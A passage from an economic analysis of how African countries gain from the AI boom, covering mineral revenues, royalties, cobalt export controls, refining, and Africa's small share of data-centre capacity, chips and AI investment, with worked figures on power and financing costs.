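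A shared computing centre also makes countries depend on a neighbour instead of a distant supplier. Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo both belong to the East African Community, but their governments have accused each other of backing armed groups. Either might hesitate to run its tax system on servers in the other country. Sharing research computing first would be easier, because an interruption would delay a project without stopping a public service. One model is LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that about ten European countries helped pay for. Half of its computing time goes to a European programme, and the contributing countries divide the rest according to how much each paid.

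## The case for earning more from the minerals AI hardware needs

African mines already supply some of the metal in servers, cables and transformers, so the continent can sell to the AI industry without having data centres. Several governments would rather earn more from this trade than compete in computing. Aboubakar Nacanabo, Burkina Faso's finance minister, told reporters in Bangkok in October 2026 that African countries must benefit more from their gold, cobalt and copper, according to Kurtenbach.

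According to Kurtenbach, the IMF agrees that some African countries are benefiting from surging prices for the critical minerals they export for use in AI and other advanced technologies. The IMF has urged these countries to use the windfalls wisely and adopt AI to make their economies more competitive.

### The minerals and their producers

Copper matters most because it carries electricity through every part of a data centre, from the transformer outside to the wiring inside each chip. The Democratic Republic of Congo (Congo), the world's second-largest producer, exported a record 1.72 million tonnes in the first half of 2026, according to Reuters' *Congo copper exports hit record levels* (2026). At the end-of-November London price of $12,094 a tonne, that copper would be worth $20.8 billion.

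The table gives prices in dollars per tonne, except for gold and platinum, which are in dollars per ounce. The 2026 prices of the first four metals are London closing prices on 30 November, from the market report *工业金属分化* (2026) by Yicai (第一财经). The gold and platinum prices are yearly averages from the World Bank's *CMO April 2026 Forecasts* (2026), so those for 2026 are forecasts.

| Metal | Use in data centres | Main African producers | 2025 price | 2026 price |
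|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Cables, transformers, chip wiring | Congo, Zambia | About 9,900 | 12,094 |
| Cobalt | Backup batteries, thin layers in some chips | Congo | About 22,000 (February) | 46,575 |
| Tin | Solder on circuit boards | Congo, Rwanda, Nigeria | About 34,000 | 40,329 |
| Aluminium | Power lines, heat sinks | Guinea (as bauxite ore) | About 2,600 | 2,790 |
| Gold | Contacts and connectors | Ghana, Mali, South Africa, Burkina Faso | 3,442 | 4,700 |
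| Platinum | Coatings in hard disks | South Africa, Zimbabwe | 1,278 | 1,950 |

Congo and Rwanda are also leading producers of tantalum, a metal used in the small capacitors that keep a server's voltage steady. Some of the revenue from this trade has gone to an armed group instead of a government. M23 rebels seized the tantalum mines around Rubaya, in eastern Congo, in 2024, and United Nations experts estimated that the rebels collected at least $800,000 a month by taxing the trade.

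### How much of the demand comes from AI

In October 2025 the World Bank (2025) warned that AI's growth could push up the prices of copper and aluminium. Prices rose, and a year later the World Bank's *Commodity Prices Set to Increase by 23% in 2026* (2026) forecast that metal prices would increase by 25% in 2026, with record highs for aluminium, copper and tin. But it attributed the rise to disrupted supply and to investment in renewable energy and electric vehicles as well as data centres. In the spring the World Bank had also listed power grids and defence manufacturing as sources of demand.

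Data centres are a small part of the copper market. The mining company BHP estimated in early 2025 that they used about half a million tonnes a year, which is less than 2% of world demand, and not all of those data centres run AI. However, a small increase in demand can move the price a lot, because a new copper mine often takes more than a decade to open and manufacturers can't easily replace the metal. A standard approximation is:

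price rise = rise in demand ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

An elasticity measures how strongly buyers or sellers respond to price. Suppose a 10% higher price leads mines to produce 1% more and buyers to use 1% less, so each elasticity is 0.1. If AI adds 1% to demand, the price rises by 1% ÷ (0.1 + 0.1), or 5%. These elasticities are only illustrative, but they show how AI could contribute to a windfall without causing most of it.

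Trade policy also raised the copper price. Traders had shipped large amounts of refined copper to the United States because they expected import tariffs, according to MiningMX's *Copper enters bear market as tariff fears and tech slump rattle demand* (2026).

AI accounts for even less of the demand for cobalt and gold. Cobalt goes mainly into batteries for electric vehicles, phones and laptops. The price of gold has risen because investors want a safe asset during wars and political uncertainty, and the World Gold Council puts all technology uses at only about 7% of demand. Yet gold has probably brought some African countries their largest windfall. Ghana earned about $11.6 billion from gold exports in 2024, when the average price was $2,388 an ounce. The same tonnage at $4,700 an ounce would bring in nearly $23 billion, and Ghana would get most of that increase even without AI data centres.

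Tin has a closer connection to electronics, since solder is its largest use. According to Camara's *Métaux et minéraux critiques* (2026), the World Bank expects tin's average price to rise by 50% in 2026, but attributes this to persistent limits on supply.

### The copper in one megawatt

The copper in one megawatt of data centre is a simple test of the African Development Bank's description of Africa as a supplier of raw materials with low value added. The Copper Development Association, an industry group, gives a figure of 27 tonnes per megawatt, based on a Microsoft data centre in Chicago. At the price of 30 November, the copper would cost:

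27 tonnes × $12,094 = about $327,000

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's own products. The lower figure works out at $50 million per megawatt, so the copper makes up:

$327,000 ÷ $50,000,000 = 0.65%

Nvidia's products make up about 70% of the cost, more than 100 times copper's share. The Chicago building is older than today's AI servers, which use far more power per rack and may need a different amount of copper. But even with twice as much copper at September's record price, copper's share would be only 1.6%. Without those increases, if all the copper came from Congo, the government's 3.5% royalty would bring in about $11,000 for each megawatt of capacity, which costs $50 million to build.

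The Bank's description is therefore right about Africa's share of the finished product but less accurate about mining. A mine with good ore can add a lot of value per dollar of sales and per worker, because it buys few inputs compared with what it sells. Congo earns a lot from copper because it sells to the whole world economy, of which data centres are a tiny part.

For the same reason, AI probably helps African copper exporters more by raising the world price than through sales to data centres. If copper makes up 0.65% of the roughly $700 billion that the five largest American technology companies plan to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026, they will buy about $4.6 billion of it. Congo and Zambia mine nearly a fifth of the world's copper, so their share would be about $900 million. But if AI raises the copper price by 5%, as in the illustration above, the two countries will earn an extra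 $2.6 billion a year on the 4.3 million tonnes they produce for all uses.

### Royalties and state stakes

A royalty is a share of a mine's sales that the owner pays to the government, usually even when the mine makes no profit. Under the schedule Zambia introduced in 2023, the royalty rate on copper rises with the price. Mine owners pay 4% on the first $4,000 of the price of a tonne, 6.5% on the next $1,000, 8.5% on the next $2,000 and 10% on everything above $7,000.

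| Copper price per tonne | Congo's royalty at 3.5% | Zambia's royalty |
|---|---|---|
| $7,000 | $245 | $395 |
| $12,094 | $423 | $904 |
| $14,779 (record of September 2026) | $517 | $1,173 |

At these rates and the November price, Zambia receives more than twice as much per tonne as Congo. Congo could raise its copper royalty without building anything, and it already charges 10% on cobalt. A higher royalty could lead mining companies to open new mines elsewhere, but they can't move existing ones, and Congo's copper ore is unusually rich. Governments also have to check what companies report, because a royalty based on the sale price raises less if a mine sells copper cheaply to its own trading office abroad.

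A state can also own part of a mine. Congo's state mining company, Gécamines, holds minority stakes in several of the largest. A stake brings in money only when the mine pays dividends, and companies often repay loans from their parent company first. A stake can also give the state a right to some of the metal, which it can sell to a buyer of its choice.

### What Congo's cobalt controls have yielded

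Congo supplies roughly three-quarters of the world's cobalt, so it has far more influence over the cobalt price than over the copper price. It banned all cobalt exports in February 2025, when the price was very low, and replaced the ban with quotas eight months later. *Congo's Cobalt Quotas Push Miners Toward Copper* (Ncube, 2026) gives the limit as 96,600 tonnes.

The policy worked at first, and the price of cobalt hydroxide, the partly processed form that Congo mainly exports, more than quadrupled. In April 2026 the office of President Félix Tshisekedi expected substantial extra revenue that year, despite growing pressure from Chinese mining companies, according to Africa Intelligence's *Kinshasa on verge of winning its bet on the cobalt market* (2026). Then the price almost halved, and Congo suspended exports again from 30 November. Its regulator, ARECOMS, said it would review the suspension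 in four months, according to MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026).

Whether the controls raised Congo's revenue depends on how much it sold as well as on the price. It shipped 61,441 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, compared with more than 145,000 in the same period of 2024. To earn the same revenue from 42% of the earlier volume, Congo needed a price about 2.4 times as high.

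| Price compared with the starting level | Volume compared with 2024 | Export earnings compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (April peak) | 42% | 1.7 times |
| 2 times (after the fall) | 42% | 0.85 times |

The controls therefore increased earnings greatly at the peak, but by November they were bringing in slightly less than unrestricted sales would have at the old price. The table uses the 2024 average as the starting price. The price had fallen further before the first ban, so the real gains over 2024 were probably somewhat smaller. However, unrestricted exports might have pushed the price lower still, and Congo can later sell the cobalt it held back.

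Congolese mines produce most of their cobalt as a by-product of copper. Because the copper is worth mining anyway, the mines can't save much by producing less cobalt, so unsold cobalt piles up. Buyers know these stocks exist, which limits how far the price can rise.

High prices also send buyers elsewhere. ARECOMS attributed the latest fall in prices to weaker consumption and growing stocks, according to AP's *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for rechargeable batteries* (2026). It has also complained of speculation. Traders worry about recycled supply too. Many carmakers already use batteries with no cobalt, and Indonesia, the second-largest producer, can increase its sales whenever Congo cuts back.

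Congo has also used the quotas to give the state a larger role. Companies had until 30 June to use their export rights for the first half of 2026, and any unused rights were to move to a state-controlled "strategic quota", according to Reuters' *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas* (2026). This discourages companies from hoarding rights. It also gives officials valuable rights to allocate, so the public gains only if officials sell them openly and the money reaches the budget.

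Even when it works, cobalt policy affects a fairly small part of Congo's income. The cobalt Congo shipped in nine months would be worth at most about $2.9 billion at the London price of 30 November. Its copper exports are worth about 11 times as much per month. A modest rise in the copper royalty could bring the government more money than a successful cobalt ban.

### How much refining at home would add

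On 29 June 2026 Congo banned exports of copper and cobalt concentrates, according to Reuters' *Congo bans exports of copper, cobalt concentrates, official order says* (2026). Concentrate is crushed ore with much of the waste rock removed. Smelting and refining then turn it into nearly pure metal, and the government wants companies to do this work in Congo.

The ban may have raised the copper price. *DR Congo Bans Copper and Cobalt Concentrate Exports, Lifting the Copper Price* (Diarra, 2026) reports that London copper reached its highest level since January after news of the ban. Chile and Peru also gain from such a rise, without having to restrict their own exports.

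Processing copper adds surprisingly little value. Mines pay smelters a fee to treat their concentrate, and in 2024 the benchmark fee was $80 per tonne of concentrate plus 8 cents per pound of copper. With 27% copper in the concentrate, this comes to:

$80 ÷ 0.27 + $0.08 × 2,205 pounds = about $470 per tonne of copper

That is less than 4% of the November copper price. Since then the fee has collapsed, because China built more smelters than the world's mines could supply. The Chilean mining company Antofagasta and a Chinese smelter agreed a fee of zero for 2026. A new African smelter would have to compete with plants that process concentrate for free and earn their money from by-products such as sulphuric acid and gold.

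This objection is weaker for Congo. Concentrate is more than half waste by weight, so smelting near the mine greatly reduces the load trucked to distant ports. Smelters also produce sulphuric acid, which Congolese mines that extract copper with acid buy in large amounts. The Kamoa-Kakula mine started up a smelter in late 2025 that can produce 500,000 tonnes of copper a year. Most other Congolese copper already leaves the country as metal, so the ban mainly extends an existing industry to the remaining copper.

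Refining adds even less value to gold. Mines usually sell bars that are already mostly gold, and refiners charge a very small percentage to purify them. Burkina Faso has opened its first gold refinery, and Kurtenbach describes a wider movement in West Africa to rewrite mining codes and ban exports of raw produce. The refinery may help mainly by letting the state weigh and test the gold before it is exported, which makes it harder for sellers to evade royalties.

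Processing adds far more to the value of bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium. Producers need about 4.5 tonnes of bauxite for one tonne of metal. That bauxite costs $315 at a rough recent price of $70 a tonne, while the aluminium sells for $2,790. Guinea, which exports more bauxite than any other country, has pressed foreign companies to build refineries. In 2025 it cancelled the licence of an Emirates Global Aluminium subsidiary that hadn't built the refinery it had promised.

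Electricity is the main obstacle to going further. Smelting one tonne of aluminium takes about 14,000 kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $1,400, or half the price of the metal. In December 2025 the mining company South32 said it would shut down Mozal, its large, established smelter in Mozambique, because it couldn't get affordable power. Guinea has rivers that could provide cheap hydropower, but building the dams would take years and a lot of capital. Until then, refining bauxite into alumina, the intermediate step in making aluminium, is more realistic because it needs much less electricity.

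Supporters of export bans often cite Indonesia, which banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020. Chinese companies built smelters there, and exports of processed nickel rose from about $3 billion in 2017 to more than $30 billion in 2022, according to the Indonesian government. But Indonesia had the largest nickel reserves in the world, cheap coal power and investors ready to build on a huge scale. Foreign companies own much of the industry and received long tax holidays, so the country kept only part of this revenue. The new smelters also produced so much nickel that its price fell.

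Congo has a strong position in cobalt, but it lacks Indonesia's power supply. China refines more than three-quarters of the world's cobalt, so the Chinese companies that own many of Congo's mines have little reason to build competing refineries there. Rivalry between China and the United States may help Congo. In December 2025 Congo and the United States signed a partnership that gives American investors the first chance to bid on certain mineral projects. The share of Congo's copper exports going to the United States and Europe has since doubled from 2025 levels. More buyers should bring Congo better terms, though letting American investors bid first reduces the competition.

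Turning metal into finished parts could add more value than refining it, but a factory needs many inputs and customers from more than one country. Congo and Zambia agreed in 2022 to develop a battery industry together. Cables and transformers would suit the copper producers too, since African power companies need them whether or not the AI boom lasts.

### Price swings and the windfall

Copper reached a record $14,779 a tonne on 8 September, when analysts thought it could soon pass $15,000, according to Reuters' *Copper set to test $15 000* (2026). By 24 November it had fallen by a fifth, to $11,826. MiningMX attributes the slump to tariff worries, weak demand in China, possible US interest rate rises, and doubts about how much copper AI infrastructure will need. Tin fell by 7.3% on 24 November.

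Copper fell 15.43% in New York over the month, its worst monthly performance since September 2011, according to Dow Jones' *Comex Copper Ends the Month 15.43% Lower at $5.4620* (2026). It still cost 4.7% more than a year earlier. The London price was $12,051 a tonne on 4 December, according to 每日经济新闻's *LME伦铜跌幅扩大，现跌3.0%，最新报12050.92美元/吨* (2026).

At Congo's current rate of exports, the price fall from September to late November would reduce sales by about $10 billion over a year. A government that had based its budget on the record price would have to borrow or cut spending, and the same fall in AI shares that hurt copper could make lenders more cautious. Mineral exporters are therefore more exposed to an AI crash than their tiny share of the finished data centre suggests.

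The standard way to manage this is to budget for a cautious price and save the rest. If Zambia budgeted for copper at $10,000 a tonne, it would count on $695 a tonne in royalties and, at November's price, save the other $209. Chile has long used a similar rule for its copper income. Saving is harder for a country with urgent needs and high-interest debt, but paying off a loan at 10% interest saves the government more than most savings funds would earn. Some of the money could pay for power lines and schools, which people need before they can follow the IMF's advice and adopt AI.

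Guinea's economy minister, Mariama Ciré Sylla, described the long-term problem as how to "leverage mining to really develop other sectors and diversify the economy". Her government is relying on a railway from the Simandou iron ore mines to the coast. Half of Guinea's people live in poverty despite its mineral wealth, and a railway that carries only ore would do little for them. It could do more if farmers and other businesses along the route could use it too.

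### Countries without these minerals

Most Africans live in countries that have little to gain from this approach. Congo, Zambia, South Africa, Zimbabwe, Guinea and Rwanda produce most of the continent's copper, cobalt, platinum, bauxite and tantalum, but have only about a sixth of its people. Gold is more widespread, though its price depends little on AI.

Mauritius, Seychelles, Cape Verde, the Comoros, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Gambia mine almost none of these metals. Benin and Somalia produce very little. Kenya and Senegal have some gold and other minerals, but not enough copper or cobalt to influence a world market. Nigeria mines tin and tantalum, but its output is tiny relative to its oil industry and its population of more than 230 million.

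These countries pay more for cables and electronics when metal prices rise, but they could supply the mining countries with transport, power, finance or equipment. Tanzania, for example, handles much of the copper trade through the port of Dar es Salaam, and Angola is doing the same through Lobito.

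## How much AI investment reaches Africa and what holds it back

Countries without minerals to sell depend more on direct AI investment, and so far they receive very little. The latest figures support the African Development Bank's claim that African economies have only a limited presence in the boom. Africa's share of the world's data centres, AI chips and AI funding is far below its share of population, and below even its much smaller share of GDP.

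| Measure | Africa | World | Africa's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.5 billion | 8.2 billion | About 19% |
| GDP | About $3 trillion | A little under $120 trillion | Just under 3% |
| Foreign direct investment, all industries, 2025 | $70 billion | $1,624 billion | 4.3% |
| Data-centre capacity, early 2026 | 360 to 600 MW | 55 to 122 GW | 0.3% to 1% |
| AI chips | A few thousand at known sites | Several million | Probably about 0.1% |
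| Foreign AI projects announced in 2025 | At most $6.9 billion | Almost $350 billion | At most 2% |
| Venture funding for AI firms, 2025 | At most $4 billion | About $200 billion | At most 2% |

### Data-centre capacity

The most detailed count of Africa's data centre capacity comes from the Africa Data Centres Association, a trade body, and the consultancy Rising Advisory. According to ITWeb, they found 360 MW in operation, 238 MW under construction and 656 MW planned, and put the operating capacity at 0.6% of the world's. The article gives the world total as 5.5 gigawatts (GW), or 5,500 MW, which can't be right because 360 MW would be 6.5% of that. The correct figure is probably 55 GW, which would make Africa's share 0.65%.

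Other counts of African capacity are higher, though none exceeds 1% of the world total. Guy Zibi of the research firm Xalam Analytics puts capacity at 500 to 600 MW, according to Okonji (2026), in *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute*. An official at the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's lender to private companies, said Africa had about 500 MW, or 1% of the world total. The Guardian Nigeria's *Africa’s digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power* reports this figure but also gives a world total of 122 GW, which would make Africa's share only 0.4%. The counts may differ because some include the server rooms that banks and phone companies run for themselves.

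Africa has about 19% of the world's population and 3% of its GDP, but only 0.6% of its capacity. Low incomes can explain a capacity share of about 3%, but something else must explain why the actual share is only a fifth of that.

Data centre capacity in megawatts also overstates Africa's part in AI, because it includes the computers that handle bank records, phone calls and video streaming. The World Bank counts only 5% of data centres in sub-Saharan Africa as ready for AI.

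The association expects African data center capacity to triple by 2030, to about 1.2 GW, while world capacity quadruples, according to TechAfrica News (2026). African capacity would triple only if companies finish every planned project, according to Radio Algérie's *Africa on Track to Triple Its Data Center Capacity by 2030* (2026). Africa would then still have about 0.6% of the world total.

### AI chips

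A count of chips would measure AI capacity better than megawatts do, but cloud companies rarely say how many they keep in each country. The largest known cluster in Africa is in Cape Town, where Cassava Technologies has more than 2,000 GPUs, according to *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs* (Bannier, 2026). Cassava is a technology group founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa. In August, three companies announced plans to install about 400 more GPUs in South Africa, according to *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work* (Moyo, 2026).

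Nvidia has said it sold about 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, launched in 2022, and it has sold millions of newer ones since. Cape Town's 2,000 chips would be 0.05% of the Hopper total.

A rough check gives a similar result. Cassava's data-centre business says 40,000 GPUs would need more than 100 MW, or about 2.5 kilowatts each. If 5% of Africa's 360 MW were ready for AI, that 18 MW could run about 7,000 GPUs, or roughly 0.1% of the several million in the world. This estimate may undercount Microsoft's and Amazon's GPUs in South Africa. It also doesn't account for differences in performance, and one of the new B300 chips in the August project can do several times the work of a 2022 model.

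### Foreign investment and venture funding

Companies announced almost $350 billion of greenfield projects in AI infrastructure and related technologies in 2025, according to UN Trade and Development's *World Investment Report 2026* (2026). In a greenfield project, a foreign company builds something new instead of buying an existing business. Data centres made up about $270 billion of the total, according to Trade Treasury Payments' *A stark contrast in FDI investment in high-income vs low-income countries*, which names seven of the ten leading host countries. None of those seven is in Africa.

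UNCTAD counts African data centres together with phone networks and other information and communication projects, for a total of $6.9 billion. Even if all of that had gone to AI, Africa's share would have been about 2%. A single data-centre project in Brazil, by the Chinese company ByteDance, was worth almost six times Africa's total. UNCTAD reports that none of Africa's ten largest greenfield projects was a data centre, and that the smallest of the ten cost $1.1 billion.

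Yet foreign companies do invest in Africa. In 2025 it received 4.3% of the world's foreign direct investment and 5.7% of the value of announced greenfield projects, both above its share of GDP. Much of the money went into oil, gas, mining and fertiliser. The obstacles must therefore affect data centres more than mines, which have to be where the ore is. Poor countries elsewhere have the same problem. Low- and lower-middle-income countries attracted about 10% of greenfield investment in AI, chips, critical minerals and other strategic industries between 2020 and 2025, compared with more than 20% in other industries.

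These figures may overstate investment because they record what companies say they will spend, and UNCTAD warns that companies may delay, shrink or cancel projects. They also leave out investment by African companies in their own countries.

It is harder to tell how much venture funding goes to AI, because many start-ups now call themselves AI companies. African start-ups in all industries raised roughly $3 billion to $4 billion in 2025, while AI firms worldwide raised about $200 billion. Even if every African start-up were an AI firm, Africa's share would be at most 2%, and it is probably much lower. But some investment in African talent is counted under other regions. InstaDeep, an AI company founded in Tunis, had moved its headquarters to London before the German drug maker BioNTech bought it in 2023 for more than £360 million.

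### A few countries have most of it

Egypt, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and South Africa together have just under 500 MW of data-centre capacity, less than France had in 2024, according to the consultancy McKinsey. Estimates for the whole continent range from 360 to 600 MW, so these five countries must have most of Africa's capacity. They have about a third of its people and nearly half of its GDP.

South Africa has about 4% of Africa's people but far more data centres than any other African country. Intelpoint's *South Africa accounts for 25% of Africa’s 249 data centres* lists 61 in South Africa, 25 in Nigeria, 19 in Kenya and fewer than ten in most countries. South Africa's share of capacity in megawatts is probably even larger than its share of sites, because the big cloud companies have concentrated their African data centres there.

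An average for the continent describes hardly any country well. South Africa has a substantial data-centre industry, while most of the other 53 countries have a few small data centres and rent the rest of their computing from abroad.

### From announcement to operation

After announcing a data centre, its backers must still find investors, buy chips, connect the building to power and sign up customers, and the project can fail at any of these stages. Of the 1,254 MW in the trade association's count, 29% is operating, 19% is under construction and 52% is only planned.

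| Project | Size or cost | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cassava, Cape Town | More than 2,000 GPUs | Operating and full |
| Stratos Lab and partners, South Africa | More than 400 GPUs | Deployment announced in August |
| Airtel, near Nairobi | $150 million | Under construction, due in July 2027 |
| Cassava, Johannesburg | 20 MW | Proposed |
| Microsoft and G42, Olkaria, Kenya | More than $1 billion | Suspended |
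| Amaco, Mombasa, Kenya | $1.5 billion | Proposed |
| Nexus AI Factory, near Casablanca, Morocco | 500 MW | Planned |

The projects that have progressed furthest are small. Cassava's Cape Town site is an "AI factory", Nvidia's term for a data centre designed for AI. In 2025 Masiyiwa discussed plans for 12,000 GPUs at five African sites, and Cassava now talks of 40,000 by 2030. Ziaad Suleman, who runs Cassava's business in South Africa and Botswana, calls the 40,000 figure "an aspiration" and says the final number will depend on customers and technology.

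*Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Cassava is trying to raise up to $1 billion, mostly for chips. The company is in talks with investors in the United States and the Middle East, but they may not reach a deal. At $40,000 a chip, $1 billion would buy at most 25,000 GPUs. Expanding from 2,000 GPUs to 40,000 would cost Cassava about $1.5 billion, not including buildings.

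Cassava has made more progress in Egypt. In September it and Vodafone Egypt launched the country's first AI factory, which offers GPUs for rent to businesses and government bodies, according to Whitehead (2026), *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*. Cassava is also working with Vodafone and the Egyptian company Elsewedy Electric on a $1 billion data-centre project.

The best-known African project has stalled. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, announced a data centre at Olkaria, a geothermal field in Kenya's Rift Valley, to run Microsoft's cloud services for East Africa. allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) attributes the project's difficulties to power supply, policy direction and public interest. It had been suspended by August, according to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026).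 Whitehead's *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (2026) reports that Microsoft has since chosen a government relations specialist to lead its East African business, which suggests that it still hopes to reach an agreement.

Airtel's Kenyan data centre, which costs less than a sixth as much as the Olkaria plan, is going ahead. Builders broke ground in September 2025, and the company has moved the opening from the first quarter of 2027 to July, according to Telecompaper's *Airtel Kenya pushes Nxtra data centre launch in Tatu City*. Airtel says the site will still have about ten times the capacity of any existing one in East Africa.

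Morocco's planned 500 MW site near Casablanca, described in *NVIDIA Confirms Morocco in Two African AI Compute Projects* (Whitehead, 2026), would have more capacity than the 360 MW that the trade association counts in all of Africa. If it is completed, most of the figures above will be out of date. But NVIDIA's involvement doesn't guarantee completion, since Olkaria also had a famous American company behind it.

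### Power

Many observers blame electricity. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) calls its availability the primary constraint on expansion, particularly in South Africa.

Olkaria shows how hard it is to supply a very large site. Microsoft and G42 planned a campus there that would start at 100 MW and eventually reach 1 GW. Kenya's peak demand is about 2.4 GW, so the first phase would have added 4% to it. The full project would have added more than 40% and used roughly the output of all the geothermal plants Kenya has built so far. The Greek company Amaco wants to avoid this problem in Mombasa by generating its own electricity (Whitehead, 2026, *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*). It would then have to finance a power plant as well as a data centre.

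Parts of some rich countries also lack grid capacity. Microsoft left a British AI project in October because of electricity delays, according to Patrizio's *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (2026). Britain still has many times Africa's data-centre capacity, so slow grid connections don't always keep investors away. The World Economic Forum notes that demand from data centres has not yet overwhelmed African power systems and thinks there is still time to adapt the grids.

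Differences between African countries also suggest that a lack of power is only part of what holds investment back. South Africa became the continent's data-centre leader despite years of severe power cuts. Ethiopia has cheap hydropower and has sold several hundred megawatts to Bitcoin miners, roughly as much as all of Africa's data centres can draw, yet it hosts few ordinary data centres. Bitcoin miners need cheap electricity and a basic internet link, while a cloud company also needs customers, fast connections and rules it can rely on.

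For AI in particular, having enough reliable power matters more than its price. An AI data centre that draws one megawatt constantly uses 8.76 million kilowatt-hours a year, so doubling the price from 10 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour would add $876,000 to its yearly bill. Nvidia estimates that a data centre of that size costs about $50 million to build. An owner who has spent that much can afford to run diesel generators for a few hours a day, but can't easily wait five years for a power line.

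### The cost of capital

Most of an AI data centre's cost comes before it earns anything, so its owner is sensitive to interest rates. If a borrower repays a loan in equal yearly instalments, each one is:

yearly payment = loan × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. Suppose an owner pays off the chips over five years, because they go out of date quickly, and the building over 20 years.

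| Loan of $1 million | Yearly payment at 8% | Yearly payment at 15% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, repaid over 5 years | $250,000 | $298,000 | 19% |
| Building, repaid over 20 years | $102,000 | $160,000 | 57% |

Chips are financed with short loans, so high interest rates add less to their cost. Most of each payment on a short loan repays the sum borrowed, and interest makes up a smaller share than it does on a long loan.

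This helps AI data centres, since most of their cost is in chips. If $35 million of the $50 million is spent on Nvidia's products, and the owner repays the rest over 20 years, the yearly payments are $10.3 million at 8% and $12.8 million at 15%. The higher rate adds $2.5 million a year, or 25%, nearly three times what doubling the price of electricity would add.

Like the building, a dam or a solar farm lasts for decades. It has no fuel bill, so nearly all of its cost is capital. High interest rates are therefore responsible for part of the electricity shortage.

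The rates of 8% and 15% are illustrative, and actual rates can be closer together. In October 2025 investors lent about $27 billion for Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana at 6.58%. Earlier that year Kenya's government sold an 11-year dollar bond at a yield of about 9.95%. At those rates, the Kenyan borrower would pay 9% more each year for chips and 28% more for a building. A private data centre in Kenya would usually pay more than the government, so the true gap is probably wider. If it borrowed in dollars and its customers paid in shillings, it would also lose money whenever the shilling fell.

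UNECA recommends loan guarantees and tax incentives to reduce the risk for investors in new technology. If a guaranteed project fails, though, taxpayers or donors bear the loss.

Popa reports that Gulf investors may see Africa as a way to spread risk after the war with Iran made data centres in the Gulf a target. But UNCTAD warns that a long conflict could keep Gulf capital at home for reconstruction.

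Expensive capital holds back African companies more than American ones. Cassava has to raise money from outside investors, while Microsoft can pay for a Kenyan data centre from its profits or borrow cheaply in the United States. Microsoft would still want a higher return in Kenya to make up for the risk, but finance alone is unlikely to have stopped the Olkaria project.

### Local demand

Idle GPUs raise costs more than high interest rates do. A $40,000 GPU repaid over five years at 8% interest costs $1.14 an hour if customers use it constantly. At 15% interest, it costs $1.36. If customers use it only half the time, each hour of use costs $2.29 even at 8%.

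The evidence on demand is mixed. According to Africa Business' *Africa Data Centre Market 2026*, the trade association's report describes African data centres that are slow to fill and businesses that are only gradually moving their computing to the cloud. Cassava, by contrast, says its AI factories filled sooner than it expected.

Both can be true because ordinary data-centre space is fairly plentiful in the main African cities, while AI chips are so scarce that a few universities, banks and start-ups can fill a site with 2,000 of them. Cassava's success shows that Africa can use more chips than it has, but it is weak evidence of demand for 20 times as many. Cassava also has a reason to emphasise that its machines are full, since it is asking investors for $1 billion.

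Forecasts of African demand for data centres differ widely. McKinsey expects demand for capacity to grow from about 0.4 GW to between 1.5 and 2.2 GW by 2030, which would require $10 billion to $20 billion of construction for the building shells alone, excluding chips. The African Energy Chamber, an industry group, forecasts that data centres' power demand will grow 9% a year, according to IntelliNews' *Africa’s data centre boom triggers shift in power investment priorities*. At that pace, reaching the low end of McKinsey's range would take about 15 years.

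More use of AI in Africa won't necessarily mean more use of African data centres, because a chatbot hosted in Ireland can answer a student in Lagos almost as quickly as one hosted in Nigeria. Local chips have an advantage when the law requires data to stay in the country or when an application needs very fast responses. Cassava is trying to attract more customers by running Nvidia's Nemotron models on its own machines and managing them for users, according to Cassava Technologies' *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption*. A bank could then use AI hosted in Africa without setting up the model itself.

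### Fragmented markets, skills and imported technology

*AI investment gap threatens Africa's future growth* (Malinga, 2026) describes a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) report that gives a different explanation. BCG blames economic fragmentation, a shortage of AI specialists and dependence on imported technology. BCG advises governments and companies, so it could earn fees from the national programmes and partnerships it recommends.

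Its argument about fragmentation is the most convincing. Africa has 54 economies, most of them too small to justify a large AI data centre. Brazil's economy is somewhat smaller than Africa's, but it has one set of laws, one currency and one national grid, and ByteDance could plan a project of about $40 billion there. A company serving all of Africa from one site would have to comply with dozens of data laws and collect payment in dozens of currencies. Brazil also has abundant hydropower and higher incomes, so fragmentation can't explain the whole difference.

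BCG's own figures weaken its argument about skills. It counts about 62,000 AI specialists in Africa, around 5% of the world total. That is larger than Africa's share of world GDP and about eight times its share of data-centre capacity. Many of these specialists work remotely for foreign employers, which suggests that well-paid AI jobs are scarcer in Africa than people qualified to do them. Training more specialists would help companies adapt AI tools, but it probably wouldn't bring many more data centres.

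Dependence on imported technology doesn't explain the investment gap well either. Malaysia and Brazil also import their AI chips, and both are among the leading hosts of new data centres. Dependence has more effect on who keeps the profits. According to BCG, African organisations often pay more for software licences than organisations elsewhere, which leaves them less to spend on computing.

### Internet connections and access to chips

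A lack of international internet links holds back African data centres less than it once did. Africa now has about 60 undersea cables, and the International Finance Corporation's data-centre specialist says the continent has moved from a "connectivity gap" to a "compute gap". Better cables can even reduce the need for local data centres, because they make foreign ones faster to use. Poor connections to homes and villages remain a serious problem, mainly because they limit the number of customers.

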